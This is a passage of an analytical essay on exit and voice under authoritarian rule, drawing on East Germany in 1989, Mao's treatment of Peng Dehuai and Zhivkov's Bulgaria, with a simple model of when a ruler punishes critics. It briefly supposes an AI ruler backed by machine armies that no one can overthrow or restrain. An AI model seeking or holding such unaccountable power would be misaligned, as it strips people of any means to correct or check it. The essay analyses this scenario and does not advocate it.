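In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left that way. Protests in East Germany grew, although Hirschman's earlier work implied they would shrink because the people most willing to complain were leaving. East Germany had used this effect deliberately by sending troublesome critics to the West. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and the police let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

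Hirschman had seen exit and voice mainly as alternatives, but in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) he accepted that they had reinforced each other. When the state failed to stop people leaving, those who stayed could see that it might also fail to stop a march. The departures also shocked loyal citizens, who wanted to save the country and now felt they had to speak up. Some crowds shouted that they wanted to get out, while others shouted that they were staying.

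Leaving was also no longer private. People who had packed in secret joined thousands of others in embassies and at railway stations, where everyone could see how many were leaving. Mueller, in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, argues that exit is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian governments. In Kuran's terms, the crowds made each person's decision to protest depend on many more people.

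Exit sometimes helped voice in East Germany, but the reasons are discouraging for people without leverage. The departures mattered because the state needed workers and because they showed that it was losing control. The Soviet Union also declined to use its troops to save the East German government. A ruler with a loyal army of machines could lose the same people without appearing weaker. Those who stayed would learn that others were unhappy, but not that a protest might succeed. Observers before 1989 mistook East Germans' silence for loyalty, and under such a ruler that silence could last indefinitely.

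### Nothing to fear and nothing to lose

A ruler who could not be overthrown might stop punishing critics because they posed no threat, and might also stop listening to them because ignoring them carried no risk. A simple calculation, not taken from the historians, suggests that either is possible, and that the ruler could even start punishing critics again.

Suppose a ruler punishes critics when *r* + *d* is greater than *v*, where *r* is the danger they pose, *d* is the ruler's dislike of criticism for its own sake, and *v* is the value of what it can learn from them. With *r* = 3, *d* = 1 and *v* = 2, it punishes them. If it becomes safe from revolt, *r* falls to 0 and it lets them speak, because 1 is less than 2. If machines then grow its food as well, news about harvests no longer matters and *v* falls to 0.5. The ruler punishes critics again, because its dislike of criticism alone now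 outweighs what it can learn from them.

If Liu was telling the truth, Mao would have spared Peng had he been certain that no faction could remove him. Bulgaria provides some support for this. Todor Zhivkov, who ruled for 35 years, asked his associates to tell him the jokes people made about him, and from the 1960s he said that people who told such jokes should not be prosecuted. Dimitrov doubts the memoirs that say Zhivkov laughed. Mao, however, may have punished Peng largely because the letter humiliated him, and being safe from revolt would not have made it less humiliating. An AI ruler might have no pride, so that *d* would be 0, but it could still dislike criticism that interfered with its plans.

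If the East German government had stopped needing its workers and fearing a loss of control, the effect on petitioners would have varied greatly depending on what they wanted. The government would have had little reason, apart from foreign currency, to keep people from visiting Hamburg, and it might have let them emigrate too. But goodwill would have been its only reason to repair their homes, because it would no longer have hoped that better housing would make people work harder or worried about what they might do without it.

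Making a ruler safe from overthrow would not stop officials from inflating harvest figures. They feared their superiors, and a secure ruler can still dismiss them. Their figures would become more accurate only if the ruler stopped rewarding good news or could check the crop another way, such as by satellite.

Citizens would also have to believe that speaking was now safe. They fear what the ruler could do to them, and a more secure ruler can do at least as much. A ruler that nobody can restrain can't easily prove that it will keep a promise of immunity, as the people who accepted Mao's invitation to criticize the party in 1957 discovered. It could earn trust by leaving critics unharmed for many years. Mao's successors cleared Peng's name in December 1978, but he had died in 1974, after Red Guards beat him.

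### The failures we remember

Historians write about the Great Leap because tens of millions of people died. If a county secretary had reported a bad harvest in some other year and the capital had quietly reduced its demands, few people would have written about it. Famous cases make rulers seem less responsive to bad news than they usually are. Meng and colleagues note that China's production per person later fell by 5 to 10 percent several times without another famine. The government was taking a much smaller share by then, and those years may reveal as much about its ability to learn as Lushan does.

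Accident and politics have also affected which records survive. East German offices normally destroyed petitions after about five years. The Bulgarian files that Dimitrov used turned up in a closet during repairs to the state archive. Liu's remarks about Peng survive in a booklet that Red Guards published in 1967 to discredit Liu, who had by then become a victim himself.

Both governments also still depended on their people. The Chinese countryside fed the cities and was the Party's main base of support, which is why the government worked so hard after the famine to persuade peasants that bad weather and corrupt officials were to blame. The government finally acted on the famine in 1960 partly because starving peasants could not bring in the next harvest. East Germany built a wall to keep its workers. The archives contain no case in which either government received the same complaints without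 depending on its people, so we can only guess how it would have treated them.
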